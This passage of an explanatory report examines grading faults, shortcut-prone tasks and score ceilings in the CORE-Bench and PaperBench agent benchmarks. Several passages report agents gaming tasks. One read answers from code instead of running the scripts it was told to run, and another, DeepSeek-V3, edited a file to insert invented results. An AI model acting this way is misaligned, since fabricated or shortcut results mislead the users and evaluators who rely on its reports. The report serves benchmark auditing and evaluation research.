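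The developers later added CORE-Bench to their Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares many models on the same tasks with the same scaffold. They used a version of CORE-Agent that could run different models. The leaderboard's page for the benchmark, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists best scores of 38% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released in February 2025) and 51% for Claude Opus 4.1 (August). Claude Opus 4.5 (November) scored only 42% with CORE-Agent.

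About a week after the developers published that result, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini sent them a scaffold that ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code instead, and the model scored 78%. Carlini had announced in March that he was joining Anthropic for a year (Carlini, 2025, *Career Update*). Anthropic makes both Opus 4.5 and Claude Code, so his employer had an interest in the result. However, the leaderboard marks the run as reproduced by the HAL team.

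Scores improved without a bigger budget. The 78% run cost about $87, or less than $2 per task, while the two runs that scored 42% cost $153 and $169. In 2024, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o cost almost $3 per Hard task.

In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Kapoor compares the two scaffolds on four models. All the scores come from the original grading script:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
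|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

With 45 tasks and one run per score, the smaller differences could be due to chance, including the one that favours CORE-Agent. The 16 extra tasks that Opus 4.5 solved in Claude Code are much less likely to be. To explain this gap, Kapoor suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have started to hinder stronger ones.

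Later results don't settle the matter. On a corrected version of the benchmark, Nadgir and colleagues found a much smaller gap for Opus 4.5, which scored 82% with CORE-Agent and 90% with Claude Code. Its successor, Opus 4.6, did better with CORE-Agent (100%) than with Claude Code (92%), so CORE-Agent doesn't lower every strong model's score. But the tasks had changed, and CORE-Agent had five hours per task while Claude Code had 45 minutes.

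### How the grader ended up with no tolerance

Carlini had also noticed that the grading script rejected some correct answers. Part of the problem lay in its rule for numbers, the 95% prediction interval based on three manual runs:

mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

With n = 3 runs, the interval extends about 4.97 standard deviations (s) to either side of the mean.

Suppose the three runs give accuracies of 0.912, 0.915 and 0.918. The mean is 0.915 and s is 0.003, so the half-width is about 0.015 and the script accepts anything from about 0.900 to 0.930. If the results are normally distributed and the agent's run is like the manual ones, its result will fall inside such an interval 95% of the time. A correct agent should fail about one noisy question in 20, which matters little because so few of the questions are noisy.

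If all three runs give exactly 0.915, s and the half-width are both zero, and the script accepts only 0.915. It would then fail an agent over a floating-point rounding difference. In double precision, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 is 0.30000000000000004, which would fail if the answer key contained 0.3.

The rule is also oddly sensitive to tiny variations in the manual runs. An agent that reports 0.9148 fails if all three runs give 0.915. If one run had given 0.916 instead, the script would have accepted anything from about 0.912 to 0.918, including 0.9148.

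The formula is valid for predicting the result of another run under the same conditions, and three identical runs are decent evidence that the next run on the same machine will match them. But the three manual runs didn't measure the variation that comes from a Hard-level agent installing its own packages, often in newer versions, and possibly taking the answer from a different output file.

Nadgir and colleagues later published their changes to the script, which now extends both ends of the interval by the default tolerance of isclose, a function in the Python library NumPy that tests whether two numbers are nearly equal. For an answer of 0.915, this adds only about 0.000009, which covers floating-point differences but not rounding, so they added a separate rule that accepts an unrounded result when the answer key contains the rounded one. They also fixed a task in which the key contained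 "True" or "False" as text and the agent gave the equivalent logical value.

### Other correct answers that failed

Kapoor wrote that some questions were underspecified, so the script failed agents for valid interpretations. He gave no examples, but Nadgir and colleagues list several questions for which they now accept more than one answer. One asks for the colour of the line with the highest value on a measure, but two plots show that measure in different colours. Another asks for the p-value of a statistical test, but the capsule's results contain three p-values, each of which stays the same on every run. A third asks for the name of a group that has one name in the figure and another in the data.

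The problem also affects a separate version of CORE-Bench written for the AI evaluation framework Inspect. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested this version by using language models to search agents' logs for faults and then checking a sample by hand. Some questions left out the number of significant digits required, so correct answers failed. In another case the expected answer was "blue", and the grader rejected "light blue" and colour codes for a matching shade.

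In December 2025, the maintainers of the Inspect version of CORE-Bench (Siegel et al.) changed its scorer to round the agent's answer to the precision of the answer key. With this change, the scorer accepts 0.9148 when the key contains 0.915, but it still rejects 0.91. If the key contains only 0.9, it also accepts a wrong answer of 0.94.

Sometimes Opus 4.5 solved a task by a method the developers hadn't expected, and the grading script marked its answer wrong. Kapoor gave no example of this either, but a task that Nadgir and colleagues describe shows how it can happen. The agent has to report a p-value from a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by drawing many random samples from the data. The paper's script sets the random seed near the beginning, so anyone who runs the whole script gets the same p-value. An agent that runs only the bootstrap skips the line that sets the seed,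 and gets a slightly different p-value each time. Three full runs would have given the grader an interval of zero width, so it would mark the agent's p-value wrong even though the partial run does the same statistical calculation.

The developers also removed the task with the dead dataset link. They had reproduced every paper by hand to avoid impossible tasks, but the link broke later.

### Do the numbers add up?

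After three days of checking, the developers accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks and dropped the task with the dead link. The score rose from 78% to 95%, and on 3 December 2025 Kapoor announced that CORE-Bench was solved. He reported that the agent still failed two tasks, in which it couldn't resolve package dependencies and identify the right results.

The 78% is 35 of the 45 tasks. The developers removed one task, leaving 44, and the leaderboard's 95.5% is 42 of those. But accepting eight more answers should have raised the passes from 35 to 43, or 97.7%. The failure count is also off by one, since the agent originally failed ten tasks, and accepting eight answers and removing one task should leave one failure, not two.

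Two explanations would fit the numbers. The task with the dead link may have been among the original 35 passes, so removing it left 34 and the eight corrections raised the total to 42. The agent would then have given the right answer without the dataset the task required. Alternatively, one of the eight faulty tasks may already have counted as a pass, so only seven grades changed.

Kapoor promised to publish details of the bugs and fixes. Nadgir and colleagues have since described the changes to the script and counted 15 tasks with errors, but their counts and examples don't show which eight answers the developers accepted in December. The discrepancy remains unexplained, but it makes little difference to the result, since under either explanation faults in the benchmark caused eight of the agent's ten original failures.

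The corrections mattered because the developers had held back a private test set, based on other papers, to use once an agent passed 80%. Opus 4.5 scored just under 80% with the original grades and well over it with the corrected ones. If all nine faults had affected every agent, even a perfect agent could have scored only 80% under the original script.

### Why nobody noticed earlier

In 2024, most agents failed before a grading error could affect their results, often because they got stuck installing packages. CORE-Agent with GPT-4o spent an average of $0.54 on each task it solved and $2.59 on each task it failed, which suggests that it either solved a task quickly or didn't solve it.

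Grader errors make up a larger share of an agent's failures as the agent improves. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects correct answers on eight of 45 tasks. An agent that does the work correctly on 20% of all the tasks will fail about 38 on average, fewer than two of them because of grader errors. Anyone reading the logs would have to find those one or two among dozens of crashed installations. An agent that does the work correctly on 95% of the tasks will fail only about ten, seven or eight of them because of grader errors.

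These figures are close to the actual results for Opus 4.5. They also explain why Kapoor recommends checking the last unsolved tasks by hand. He found automatic grading good enough up to scores of about 80% on CORE-Bench, but that threshold depends on how many tasks are faulty. If only one task in 45 had a grading error, most failures of an agent scoring 90% would still be genuine.

More capable agents also find more ways to solve a task. When writing the questions, the developers usually expected agents to run the whole script and read the result from a certain file. An agent that understands the code well enough to run only the relevant part, or to calculate a value directly instead of reading it from a plot, can give a correct answer in a form the developers hadn't planned for.

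### The case against rechecking only failures

A skeptic could object that the developers' check was biased toward a higher score. Kapoor describes a check of answers that the script had marked wrong, but doesn't mention a similar check of the 35 passes. Checking only the failures can raise the score by finding correct answers that were rejected, but it can't lower the score by finding passes that the agent guessed, even if both errors are equally common. Someone whose company built the agent also has more reason to look into its failures than its successes.

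An agent could pass some CORE-Bench tasks without doing the work. Mohl and colleagues describe one in which GPT-5.4 had to run three scripts in order and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. The agent opened the plotting script, which contains both labels. It later noted that its instructions were to run the scripts, but considered doing only the last step. It eventually took the labels from the code without running any of the scripts. A human reviewer gave this the most serious rating, which is for faults that affect whether an agent passes.

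The Inspect version may also have made some tasks too easy. Its maintainers corrected the file paths of run scripts that the software was supposed to delete. If the wrong paths had left any of these scripts in place at the Hard level, agents could have read in them the command they were meant to work out.

None of this shows that Opus 4.5 took shortcuts in the December run. Mohl and colleagues tested other models, and their examples of CORE-Bench exposing answers come from its Easy and Medium levels. Still, seven invalid passes would be enough to bring the score below 80%, to 35 of 44 (79.5%). That many is plausible, since Nadgir and colleagues later found 20 Hard tasks in which an agent could get the answer from existing files with little or no work.

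They provide the best test of the objection because they checked passes as well as failures. They removed or edited the tasks with shortcuts, corrected the errors, and added ten new tasks to make a 39-task version. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code passed 35 of these, or 89.7%. That is lower than 95.5%, as the objection predicts, but the drop could easily be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 76% to 96%) or to the change of tasks.

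The objection is therefore right about the 95% score, which is probably a little too high and certainly less reliable than a score from a two-sided check. It is a much weaker argument that Opus 4.5 couldn't do the work, since the agent still passed about 90% of the tasks without the known shortcuts, and several other agents scored 97% or more.

One-sided checking causes a bigger problem when people compare agents. The leaderboard gives a manually checked score for only one of its 49 entries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code is listed at 62%, or 28 tasks, but the same faults may have lowered its score too. If it had correctly done all eight tasks that the developers regraded for Opus 4.5, and had failed the one they removed, its corrected score would be 36 of 44, or 82%. Comparing 95% with 62% could therefore make the gap look more than twice as large as it is. Likewise, the 42% that Opus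 4.5 scored with CORE-Agent should be compared with 78%, not 95%.

### What the developers warned about

Kapoor acknowledged that correcting a benchmark makes it harder to compare scores over time. Agents tested before and after the corrections have effectively taken different tests. The rise from 21% in 2024 to 78% in 2025 is the fairer measure of progress because both scores come from the original script, although the scaffold, model and state of the web had all changed.

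He pointed out that changes to websites can also alter a benchmark's difficulty. As more sites add CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out automated programs, a task that requires a download may become harder for an agent. CORE-Bench agents use the web to install packages and sometimes to fetch data, so an agent's score could drop between two runs even if neither the agent nor the task files had changed.

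Kapoor also warned that reproducing papers in practice may be harder than solving CORE-Bench. The developers had left out any paper whose code took more than 45 minutes to run, and the agent had to recover only a few results from each paper. The tasks were also easier because each capsule had to include a README, be smaller than 10 GB, label its results clearly and run with a fairly simple command.

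The 45-minute limit matters especially in machine learning, where training a model can take days. RECLAIM's agents reproduced only one result in 48 attempts at its twelve most compute-intensive papers. Those agents were not the strongest available, and some of the papers had no released code, so running time can't explain all the failures. But an agent that finds a mistake after two days of training may not have the time or budget to try again, whereas it could fix and rerun a ten-minute script several times within an hour.

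## What did a full audit of CORE-Bench find?

In December 2025, CORE-Bench's developers rechecked the failures of a single agent. Nadgir and colleagues published a broader audit in June 2026, which covered both the passes and failures of several strong agents. It found at least one defect in 31 of the 45 Hard tasks. Four of the benchmark's five creators worked on the audit, so they knew the tasks well but were also judging their own work. The team has published its code, data and logs, so others can check the verdicts.

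### How the audit worked

An agent's log for a single task can contain more than 200 messages, so reading every log by hand would have taken too long. The team used Docent, an online tool in which a language model reads each log and flags those that fit a written description. The models were GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, and their instructions depended on the grade:

- If the agent failed, they checked whether it had in fact done the whole task and given an answer that made sense in light of what it had seen.
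- If the agent passed, they checked whether it had failed to reproduce the paper's code or had not done the right final calculation.
- In both cases, they checked whether the agent could have read the answer in a file that existed before it ran anything, or got it from such a file by a trivial step such as counting.

People then inspected every failure and every task that the models had flagged, but they did not necessarily read passes that the models had not flagged.

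*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) had already used Docent to analyze CORE-Bench logs, mainly to learn how agents behave. It found, for example, that agents hit an obstacle in their environment, such as a package that would not install, in 40% of failed attempts and 11% of successful ones. The audit compared what happened in each log with the grade, so it could also find faults in the tasks.

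### Comparing the grade with the log

For each attempt, the team compared the grade with its judgements of the process (reproducing the paper's code) and the computation (working out the answer). The combination suggested what to do about the task:

| Grade | Process | Computation | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Correct | Correct | The agent did the task | None |
| Pass | Correct | Incorrect | It ran the code but took the answer from an existing file | Remove the task |
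| Pass | Incorrect | Correct | It ran only the part it needed or wrote a short script of its own | None |
| Pass | Incorrect | Incorrect | It guessed the answer or took it from an existing file | Remove the task |
| Fail | Correct | Correct | The question, answer key or grader is faulty | Edit the task or the grading |
| Fail | Correct | Incorrect | It made a mistake in the final calculation | None |
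| Fail | Incorrect | Correct | It reported the answer wrongly | None |
| Fail | Incorrect | Incorrect | It failed the task | None |
| Fail | Unsolvable | Unsolvable | The task needs data or software that nobody can get | Remove the task |

Removing a task makes sense even when an agent has run all the paper's code and only copied the final number from an old results file. Another agent could copy the same number without running anything, and the grader could not tell the two apart.

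The scheme allows agents to pass after running only part of the code. This is reasonable, since a researcher who wants one figure from a paper often does the same. It is less clear how to treat a partial run that fails. For example, the bootstrap p-value differs slightly from the key if an agent skips the rest of the script. According to the table, a sound computation with an incomplete process is the agent's error and the task needs no change, but Nadgir and colleagues list this task among the faulty ones. That seems fairer, because they would have accepted the same partial run if its number had happened to match. The table is therefore a guide to the usual cases, and the team still had to use its judgement.

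### Defects in 31 of 45 tasks

The audit's counts for the original 45 tasks were as follows:

| Defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | 1 |
| Faulty or unclear question | 3 |
| Grading error | 7 |
| Unsolvable task | 4 |
| **Tasks with an error** | **15** |
| **Tasks open to a shortcut** | **20** |
| Tasks in both groups | 4 |
| **Tasks with any defect** | **31** |

The unsolvable tasks include those whose results change from run to run and those with missing data or software. The December check, which covered only one agent, had found nine tasks with errors.

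The team removed 16 of the 31 defective tasks and edited the other 15. Some edits dropped or reworded a question, while others changed the answer key or the grading script. The decision table prescribes removal for shortcuts, but 20 tasks had one, so the team must have edited at least four of these instead of removing them, perhaps because the shortcut affected only one of the task's questions.

These figures count defective tasks, not wrong grades. A task counts as open to a shortcut if an agent could take one, whether or not any agent did, so finding shortcuts in 20 of 45 tasks does not mean that 44% of passes were undeserved. Similarly, a rounding fault affects only agents that report the number in the form the grader rejects.

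### Answers that required no reproduction

Nadgir and colleagues take their worked examples from CORE-Bench Hard and an early version of a second set of tasks. One example is the question about the blue line. Matplotlib's first default colour is blue, so the line's label is usually the first one in the plotting code, and an agent could guess it from that.

Another question asks how many counter-arguments about methods were made to defend an original study after a replication contradicted it. A single command can answer this by counting the rows marked "TRUE" in the "methodsCounter" column of a table in the capsule.

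This case is harder to judge. If the paper's script also gets the figure by counting those rows, the agent has done the same calculation, and the audit generally accepts short scripts that agents write themselves. The team rejected trivial operations on files that already exist, which is sensible because a one-line count does not show that the agent can install the paper's software or run its analysis. But what counts as trivial is partly a matter of opinion, and other auditors could have arrived at a number somewhat above or below 20.

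To prevent guessing, Siegel and colleagues used questions such as those with open-ended numerical answers, but an agent can still look up the answers. For example, an agent would be unlikely to guess that exactly 37 rows in a table meet some condition, but it could count them if it had the table.

Some tasks may have had only guessable questions. In one log that Kapoor and colleagues show, the model o4-mini could not run a paper's simulations of scheduling methods, which assign computing jobs to machines. It guessed which method used the most energy and which had the shortest average wait, and its answer contained nothing else. If there were six methods to choose from, two random guesses would both be right one time in 36. An agent with some information about the methods would have better odds.

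Kapoor and colleagues give several other examples from CORE-Bench. o4-mini searched the code for an axis label instead of making the figure. When GPT-5 could not reproduce a paper's code, it calculated the values from the data using a different method than the one specified. DeepSeek-V3 got errors when it ran a script, so it edited the file to insert invented results. In most of these cases, the agent took a shortcut after the proper method failed. Shortcuts may therefore raise the scores of weak agents more than those of strong ones, which need them less often.

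These examples also cast some doubt on one of the audit's main arguments. Nadgir and colleagues say that weaker agents got stuck too early to expose either grading errors or shortcuts. This is less convincing for shortcuts, because an agent can search a script for a label without getting any of the paper's software to work. On the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor o4-mini at its low reasoning setting scored above 18%, yet both appear in the list of shortcuts published in October 2025, before anyone had tested Opus 4.5 on the benchmark.

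### Questions with more than one right answer

One question asks which line in a plot shows the most model evaluations at iteration 10. Its answer was the same in the developers' three original runs but varied when they ran the script again.

Three matching runs are weak evidence that an answer of this kind is stable. Suppose the script gives one label 80% of the time and another label 20% of the time. The chance that three runs all agree is

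0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52%,

so the developers would miss the problem slightly more often than not. The grader would then usually fail one correct run in five. To have a 95% chance of seeing both labels, the developers would need 14 runs.

Siegel and colleagues had required results to vary little between runs, but even small variation can change the answer when a question asks for a name. If two lines on a plot are almost level at iteration 10, a tiny change in the numbers can reverse which one is higher.

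The curve whose value depends on the Python version is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of true cases a classifier catches at each false alarm rate. The agent has to report the share caught when the false alarm rate is 0.4. Python 3.6 and Python 3.12 give different values, so the developers could not have exposed the problem by running the script more times under Python 3.6.

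The question with three valid p-values is ambiguously worded. It asks about a Kruskal-Wallis test, which uses ranks to compare groups, and mentions both "Group 0-2" and "Group 1 vs. Group 3". Accepting all three p-values is fair to an agent that reads the question reasonably, but it also passes an agent that picks one of them at random. If the developers still knew which comparison they had meant, they could have named it in the question, which would then still test whether an agent can find the right result.

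### The corrected benchmark

The corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks. The team kept 14 original tasks unchanged, edited 15 others, and added ten new ones. The new tasks come from 27 candidates that were written for a competition called AgentBeats and went through the same log analysis as the original tasks. Medicine now has the most tasks (16, up from 13), while computer science has fallen from 18 to 13 and social science from 14 to 10.

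The grading script now allows for floating-point differences, unrounded results and logical values, and it accepts several answers to some questions. One such question is which two cell types have the most strongly correlated proportions in a set of samples. The plots support two answers, so the script accepts either pair, in any order.

The general rounding rule covers agents that report more digits than the answer key, but not agents that report fewer. One task asks for the area under a curve, which appears unrounded in the plot's title and rounded to three decimals in its legend. Claude Opus 4.6 calculated 0.4929241 in three scaffolds and submitted 0.493 each time. The team listed both forms as correct for that task.

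Nadgir and colleagues report 20 runs on v1.1. Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent passed all 39 tasks. Five runs, all with OpenAI models in Codex CLI, passed 38 (97.4%). (The paper's text mentions four, but its results table lists five.) The lowest score was 51.3%, for GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent, although the same model scored 94.9% in Codex CLI at the same reasoning setting.

The best agents did not depend on the known shortcuts, since they still passed nearly everything after the team removed those shortcuts. The corrected grader seems to cause few of the remaining failures. Of the 56 failures the team classified, 18 came from the wrong metric or calculation. Only three involved precision, rounding or the format of the answer, and some of those may have been the agent's fault. In December, by contrast, faults in the benchmark caused eight of Opus 4.5's ten failures.

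### Why 89.7% is not a fall from 95%

Opus 4.5 in Claude Code passed 35 of the 39 tasks in v1.1, or 89.7%. In December it had scored 95% and failed only two tasks, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Too much else had changed between the two results for the difference to show how much shortcuts had inflated the earlier score.

The two versions have at most 29 tasks in common, and the team had edited 15 of those. Suppose Opus 4.5 failed the same two tasks as in December and two of the ten new ones. It would then have passed 35 of 39 without doing worse on the original tasks.

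The grading also differed. The developers corrected the December score by hand, but for v1.1 they built their corrections into the tasks and the script, so the same rules applied to every agent. Those rules could be stricter or more lenient than the developers' judgement of a particular answer.

The 45-minute time limit also lowered the later score. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had seven failures between them in that scaffold, and five were timeouts. Opus 4.6 had three of the seven failures, so at least two of Opus 4.5's four were timeouts. In one of these, Opus 4.5 spent most of its time trying to install R packages. It had worked out the correct answer from intermediate data but did not finish before the limit. With a little more time, it would have scored 36 out of 39, or 92.3%.

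At least one of the other failures was a real error by the agent. It could not compile an R package, so it rewrote part of the analysis with different preprocessing and got the wrong value.

A fairer comparison would grade a single run on the 29 surviving tasks under both the old and the new rules, to show how much the corrected grading matters. Measuring the effect of the shortcuts would also require counting the passes in the December log that depended on them.

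### A second suite from other fields

The team also built CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution") to see whether agents do as well in fields that the original benchmark does not cover. It has ten tasks from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science, though v1.1 already covers computer science.

The suite began as 30 tasks that the developers had written at the same time as CORE-Bench Hard. The team first screened them using logs from Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent and GPT-5.2 in OpenCode. It removed 12 tasks, edited eight and added six, which left 24. It then examined the failures in 12 runs with Codex CLI, found more errors, removed another five tasks and regraded one, which left 19. In total, the team removed 17 (47%) of the 36 tasks that were ever in the suite.

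The 12 Codex CLI agents scored between 84.2% and 100% on the final version. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting both passed every task. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the near-perfect scores on v1.1 carry over to other fields.

The evidence for this is fairly weak because the suite has only 19 tasks. Each task is worth more than five percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for a perfect score extends down to 83%. The suite could reveal a very large drop in performance in physics or engineering, but it could easily miss a drop of ten points.

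The last round of removals may also have made the scores look better. The team examined only tasks that agents had failed, and the 12 runs appear to be the ones whose scores it reports. If an agent had passed 19 of the 24 tasks and failed only the five later removed, its score would have risen from 79% to 100%. Removing those tasks was right if they were broken, but this round, like the December check, was likely to raise the scores and very unlikely to lower them.

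### What log analysis can miss

Nadgir and colleagues warn that log analysis can miss defects. A language model can search only for behaviour that someone has described to it, and people have to check its verdicts. Some defects also appear only in the runs of particular agents. In the second suite, for example, the logs of three capable agents had not exposed the defects in the five tasks that the team later removed. The team therefore plans to keep updating both suites as it finds new problems.

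Docent's flags seem fairly reliable. Kapoor and colleagues checked 31 CORE-Bench logs that Docent had flagged for one type of behaviour, and agreed with all 31 flags. In similar checks on two other benchmarks, they agreed with 87% and 94% of the flags. But they did not measure how many cases Docent had missed, because that would have meant reading long, complicated logs that it had not flagged.

The audit could have missed problems in the same way. People inspected all the failures, so its count of errors is probably close to complete for the agents it covered. Its count of shortcuts depends more on the language models, because an undeserved pass looks like any other. If the models caught four out of five tasks with shortcuts, the true number would be 25 instead of 20, and some of the five they missed could still be in v1.1. The team could estimate how many shortcuts the models missed by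 reading a random sample of the unflagged passes. If people read 100 of these logs and found no shortcuts, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the unflagged passes involved one.

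## How far do defective tasks limit the score an agent can reach?

The CORE-Bench audit counted faulty tasks, but a fault's effect on a score also depends on the agent. When a grader rejects the right answer, only agents that can do the task lose points.

### A simple model

Suppose that nobody can pass a share u of a benchmark's tasks, that every agent passes a share g without doing the work, and that a particular agent solves a share p of the remaining, sound tasks. Its score is

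score = g + (1 − u − g)p.

The benchmark's ceiling is 1 − u, the score of an agent that solves every sound task, and its floor is g, the score of an agent that solves none.

CORE-Bench's developers found nine faulty tasks out of 45 in December 2025. If every agent failed all nine and there were no shortcuts, u would be 9/45 and the ceiling would be 80%. An agent that solves half of the sound tasks would score 40%, and one that solves 95% of them would score 76%. The faults would lower the weaker agent's score by 10 points and the stronger one's by 19, which would narrow the gap between them from 45 points to 36.

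The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate an agent's ability from its score. Claude Opus 4.5 originally passed 35 tasks (78%), which is 97% of the 36 that were passable on this assumption. That is close to the 95% reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* after the developers regraded its answers by hand. The 21% that CORE-Agent scored with GPT-4o in 2024 becomes 26%. The same nine faults would have lowered the score by about 5 points in 2024 and almost 20 a year later.

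Now suppose that agents can also pass another 20% of the tasks through shortcuts:

| Sound tasks solved | Score with no defects | Score with 20% impossible | Score with 20% impossible and 20% shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 16% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 95% | 95% | 76% | 77% |

With both kinds of defect, the middle agent gets the same score as it would on sound tasks alone, although two-fifths of the tasks don't measure its ability. The errors cancel when p = g/(u + g), which is 50% here. Weaker agents score too high and stronger ones too low, so the gap between the agents in the last two rows falls from 45 points to 27. If the agents on a leaderboard solve 50% of the sound tasks on average, their average score will be correct, but their individual scores will be compressed towards 50%. Only 27 of 45 tasks would still separate agents, so the benchmark would be about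 as informative as a sound one with 27 tasks.

### Defects that fail only some runs

The model assumes that agents either always fail or always pass a given defective task, but CORE-Bench results show that this is too strict. Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks, and four of those 15 also allowed a shortcut. If every agent had failed the other 11, none could have passed more than 34 tasks. Opus 4.5 passed 35 under the original script, so it must have passed at least one of those 11.

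Rounding faults and unstable answers, for example, fail only some correct runs. To allow for this, let r be the average chance that an agent fails a task after doing it correctly, and q the average chance that it passes without doing it correctly. If neither chance depends on whether the agent is able to do the task,

score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)q = q + (1 − r − q)p.

The same formula applies, with r in place of u and q in place of g. But the ceiling is now an average, so a lucky run can exceed it. Suppose that nine of 45 tasks each reject correct work half the time. A flawless agent would average 90%, but there is about an 85% chance that the best of 20 such runs would pass at least 43 tasks (96%). Someone who looked only at the top score on the leaderboard might conclude that the benchmark had almost no faults.

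The values of r and q also differ between agents, so each agent has its own ceiling and no single correction is right for all of them. The ceiling depends on the scoring rule too. CORE-Bench requires every answer in a task to be right, so if a grader wrongly rejects 3% of correct answers, independently of one another, a faultless agent will fail 3% of tasks with one question but 22% of tasks with eight.

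Recorded passes limit how many tasks can be impossible. Nadgir and colleagues found that Opus 4.5, like GPT-5.4, passed every task on the corrected CORE-Bench v1.1 in at least one scaffold. If those passes were genuine, v1.1 has no impossible tasks, though some tasks may still occasionally reject correct work. Opus 4.5 scored 82% with both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Each run failed seven tasks, so they shared only one failure, whereas impossible tasks would have failed in both runs.

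### PaperBench's ceiling

PaperBench gives partial credit, so its ceiling is the share of the marks that a faultless submission would earn. Each paper counts equally in the final score, according to *ReproAgent* (2026), which presents a system for turning papers into code, so an item tends to matter more in a short rubric than in a long one. The ceiling therefore can't be calculated by counting the defective items among the 8,316 in the rubrics. If the items within each rubric had equal weight, an impossible item would lower the ceiling by about 0.07 percentage points in the shortest rubric, which has 69 items, and by less than 0.003 points in the longest, which has 1,963.

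Starace and colleagues do not estimate the highest score an agent can reach. Grading the original authors' code would not provide an estimate, because that code has gaps and bugs and lacks the single script that every submission must include. Without that script, a submission gets zero for every item about running experiments or matching results, so the released code would score well below what a complete replication could earn.

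The benchmark's human baseline does not set an upper limit on scores either. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. Those attempts reached 48 hours on three of the papers, where they averaged 41.4% and OpenAI's o1 averaged 26.6%. The hours included time when experiments ran unattended, and participants could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

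The breakdown of the human score suggests that participants didn't finish the work. They earned 72.4% of the marks for code, 20.4% for running experiments and 8.9% for matching results. This pattern would arise if they spent most of their time writing code and ran short of time for the experiments. Unreachable results could also have lowered the score for matching results, but they wouldn't explain why so many experiments never ran.

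The 41.4% is also easy to misuse because it covers only three papers. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) compares it with the best agent's 21% from the original study, which is an average over all 20 papers. On the three papers that people attempted, the gap between people and o1 was about 15 points, not the 20 that this comparison suggests.

Time limits may also lower the maximum score, even if tests of today's agents don't show it. In the original experiments, Starace and colleagues reran each submission on a fresh machine for up to 12 hours. The agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average, and all finished in time. But fully replicating a paper whose rubric has 1,815 items about running experiments could take far longer, and an agent good enough to attempt it might be the first to hit the limit.

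### The latest PaperBench scores

Chen and colleagues report some of the most recent results for all 20 papers. Their system, AiScientist, scored 33.7% with GLM-5 and 30.5% with Gemini-3-Flash. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 29.5%. These agents had 24 hours per paper, and GPT-5.4 graded their work. In the original experiments, most agents had 12 hours, and o3-mini graded all of them. The best original score, 26.0% for o1 with a 36-hour limit, is therefore not directly comparable. Newer models may well do better.

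The results give a rough lower bound on the highest score an agent could reach. Chen and colleagues tested seven systems, and the best score on each paper averages 37.5%. If the judge graded that work correctly, a faultless agent could score at least as much. The true maximum could be much higher, since different systems may have passed different items on the same paper. Counting every item that at least one system passed would give a better bound.

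None of the seven systems scored above 11% on either of two papers about reinforcement learning. One introduces a training method called RICE. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.8% on it in 2025 under the older judge, so either the newer systems did worse or the newer judge is stricter. The other paper is about why models forget skills during further training. The best of the seven systems scored 10.1% on it, close to the 2025 scores of o1 (9.8%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (9.3%). Scores could stay this low because the paper is hard or because nobody can satisfy its rubric, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

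For its safety report on GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI used a version of PaperBench with a different ceiling. It tested models on ten of the papers, each needing less than 10 GB of external data, and did not let them browse the web. Leaving out papers with large datasets may remove some broken environments, while the ban on browsing may make other tasks harder. Scores on this subset therefore aren't directly comparable to scores on the full set.

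### How the judge lowers a perfect score

Even if every item in a rubric is achievable, PaperBench's language-model judge will wrongly fail some of them. Let t be the share of satisfied items that it passes and f the share of unsatisfied items that it passes by mistake. A submission that satisfies a share s of the rubric will get, on average,

score = f + (t − f)s,

as long as the errors are spread evenly over the weights. A perfect submission scores t. In a test against human grades, Starace and colleagues found that their judge had an average recall of 0.83. Recall is the share of true cases that a classifier finds. If 0.83 is a fair stand-in for t, a perfect submission would score about 83%. It is only a stand-in, because the published figure is an average of separate recalls and Starace and colleagues do not report the one for satisfied items alone. A rubric with hundreds of items evens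 out the luck from one grading to the next, but the average loss remains.

The judge evidently passes few items by mistake when a submission is poor, since the weakest agent in the main experiment averaged only 2.6%. If the judge passes 83% of satisfied items and 2% of unsatisfied ones, a submission that satisfies 40% of the rubric would score about 34%, a loss of 6 points. A perfect submission would lose 17. As with the nine faulty CORE-Bench tasks, the error grows with the quality of the work.

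The loss for a complete replication could be larger than these numbers. When a submission is too long for the judge to read in full, the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads at most ten for each item. A complete replication probably has more code than a partial one, so the judge is more likely to miss the file that matters. The test against human grades used only partial replications of five papers, so it doesn't show how the judge would grade a complete one.

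PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant that grades only the code, avoids unreachable results because nobody runs the experiments. However, the judge is least accurate on code items, where its F1 was 0.72, compared with 0.94 on items about matching results. A high ceiling on Code-Dev would also be little evidence of a high ceiling on the full benchmark, because o1's scores on the two correlated only weakly (r = 0.48).

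### What 39 tasks can resolve

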